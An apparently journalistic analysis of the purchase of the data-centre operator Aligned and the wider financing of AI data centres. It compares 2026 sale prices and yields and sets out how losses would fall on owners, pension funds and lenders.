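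The day before the buyers announced the Aligned deal, BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, told CNBC, "Well, there's a bubble in investing," then asked whether a bubble had to be a bad thing, Fortune reports. Fink argued that the US needs the investment if it is to lead in AI. He may be right, but the buyers could still lose money. Investors in the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s lost fortunes on cables that turned out to be very useful. BlackRock also earns fees on the money it invests, so Fink has an interest in more investment.

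Demand is a better answer to worries about losses than national strategy is. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48%. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The four hyperscalers together had positive free cash flow over the year even after their enormous spending, so as a group they had funded that spending from their own businesses.

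Some of the cloud companies' customers are AI developers that rely on investors' money. Profits will also take longer to arrive than revenue. Meta says that its Muse AI is very expensive to run, but that it expects a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency within a year, which would let Muse become profitable as its revenue grows. Such an improvement could reduce the need for data centres, although in recent years AI use has grown faster than efficiency.

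The evidence better fits a real shortage of computing, financed in an increasingly fragile way, than a boom without customers. The Bank of England found that losses had so far spread between markets only to a limited extent, and it doesn't predict a crash. But Aligned's buyers paid for several gigawatts of capacity that will open over years, so they could still lose money if the shortage ends before those buildings have tenants.

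### What buyers were paying for other data centres

Sales of data centres in 2026 give some idea of what Aligned might fetch, provided the comparison allows for what each buyer received.

| Data centres | Price per MW | First-year income as a share of price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in Northern Virginia, June | $27.1 million | over 6.5% | Data centres leased for 15 years, including the cost of finishing them |
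| 13 Amazon buildings, November | $7.7 million | 7.0% | Powered shells, leased for 12 years |
| Aligned, July | $6.25 million | Not public | Running, unfinished and planned capacity |

A powered shell comes with a power connection, but the tenant fits out the building. Amazon pays for most of the expensive electrical and cooling equipment, so its rent is only about $45 per kilowatt a month. The low price per megawatt therefore does not mean the market collapsed between June and November. Aligned mostly supplies the equipment as well as the shell, so its finished buildings are more like the Virginia ones, although few markets are as expensive as Northern Virginia.

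The yields are easier to compare. A rise in yield from 6.5% to 7% would lower the price of the same income by about 7%, but Amazon's buildings are in Northern Indiana and Mississippi, where investors might want a higher yield anyway. The two deals are therefore weak evidence of falling values. They do show that large buyers were still paying for long leases with strong tenants during the sell-off in shares.

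Stock-market investors were less patient, especially with developers. By mid-afternoon on 20 November, Digital Realty's shares were down 5.1% for the day and Applied Digital's were down 13.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but the difference makes sense because Digital Realty owns a large portfolio of running data centres, while Applied Digital depends much more on unfinished projects. Aligned has some of each. Its shares are not publicly traded, so its owners rely on periodic valuations that could take months to reflect a similar fall.

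### Who would bear a loss

The owners lose first, so if Aligned's value fell by 10%, the $4 billion loss would come entirely out of the equity held by AIP, MGX and GIP. A pension fund that had invested $100 million in the purchase would be down $19 million on paper, before fees. It couldn't easily sell its stake, since investors in private funds usually have to wait for the manager to sell. MGX's losses would fall mainly on Abu Dhabi's state-backed investors, and losses at the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek would reduce the savings of Kuwait and Singapore.

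Aligned alone is too small to matter much to most pension funds, but data centres as a group matter more. Digital infrastructure makes up 25–30% of a typical global infrastructure fund, up from 5% within the past decade, according to S&P Global's *Growing threat of AI disruption boosts private infrastructure fundraising* (2026). If a pension fund keeps 5% of its assets in such funds and their digital holdings lose half their value, it loses about 0.7% of its assets. But the pension fund may also own data centres through property and private equity funds, as Brent Burnett of the investment firm Hamilton Lane warns, and its Nvidia and Microsoft shares would probably fall at the same time.

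If Aligned's debt is $19 billion, its lenders as a group would be safe until the company had lost more than half its value. Individual lenders could lose money much sooner, because many of the loans depend on particular buildings. A bank that financed an unfinished campus without a tenant could lose money while Aligned as a whole was doing well. Noteholders with a claim on the rent from four busy campuses could be paid in full even if the owners lost everything. Pension funds and insurers are among the lenders to Aligned's $2.58 billion credit facility, so some pension savers may be exposed both as owners and as lenders.
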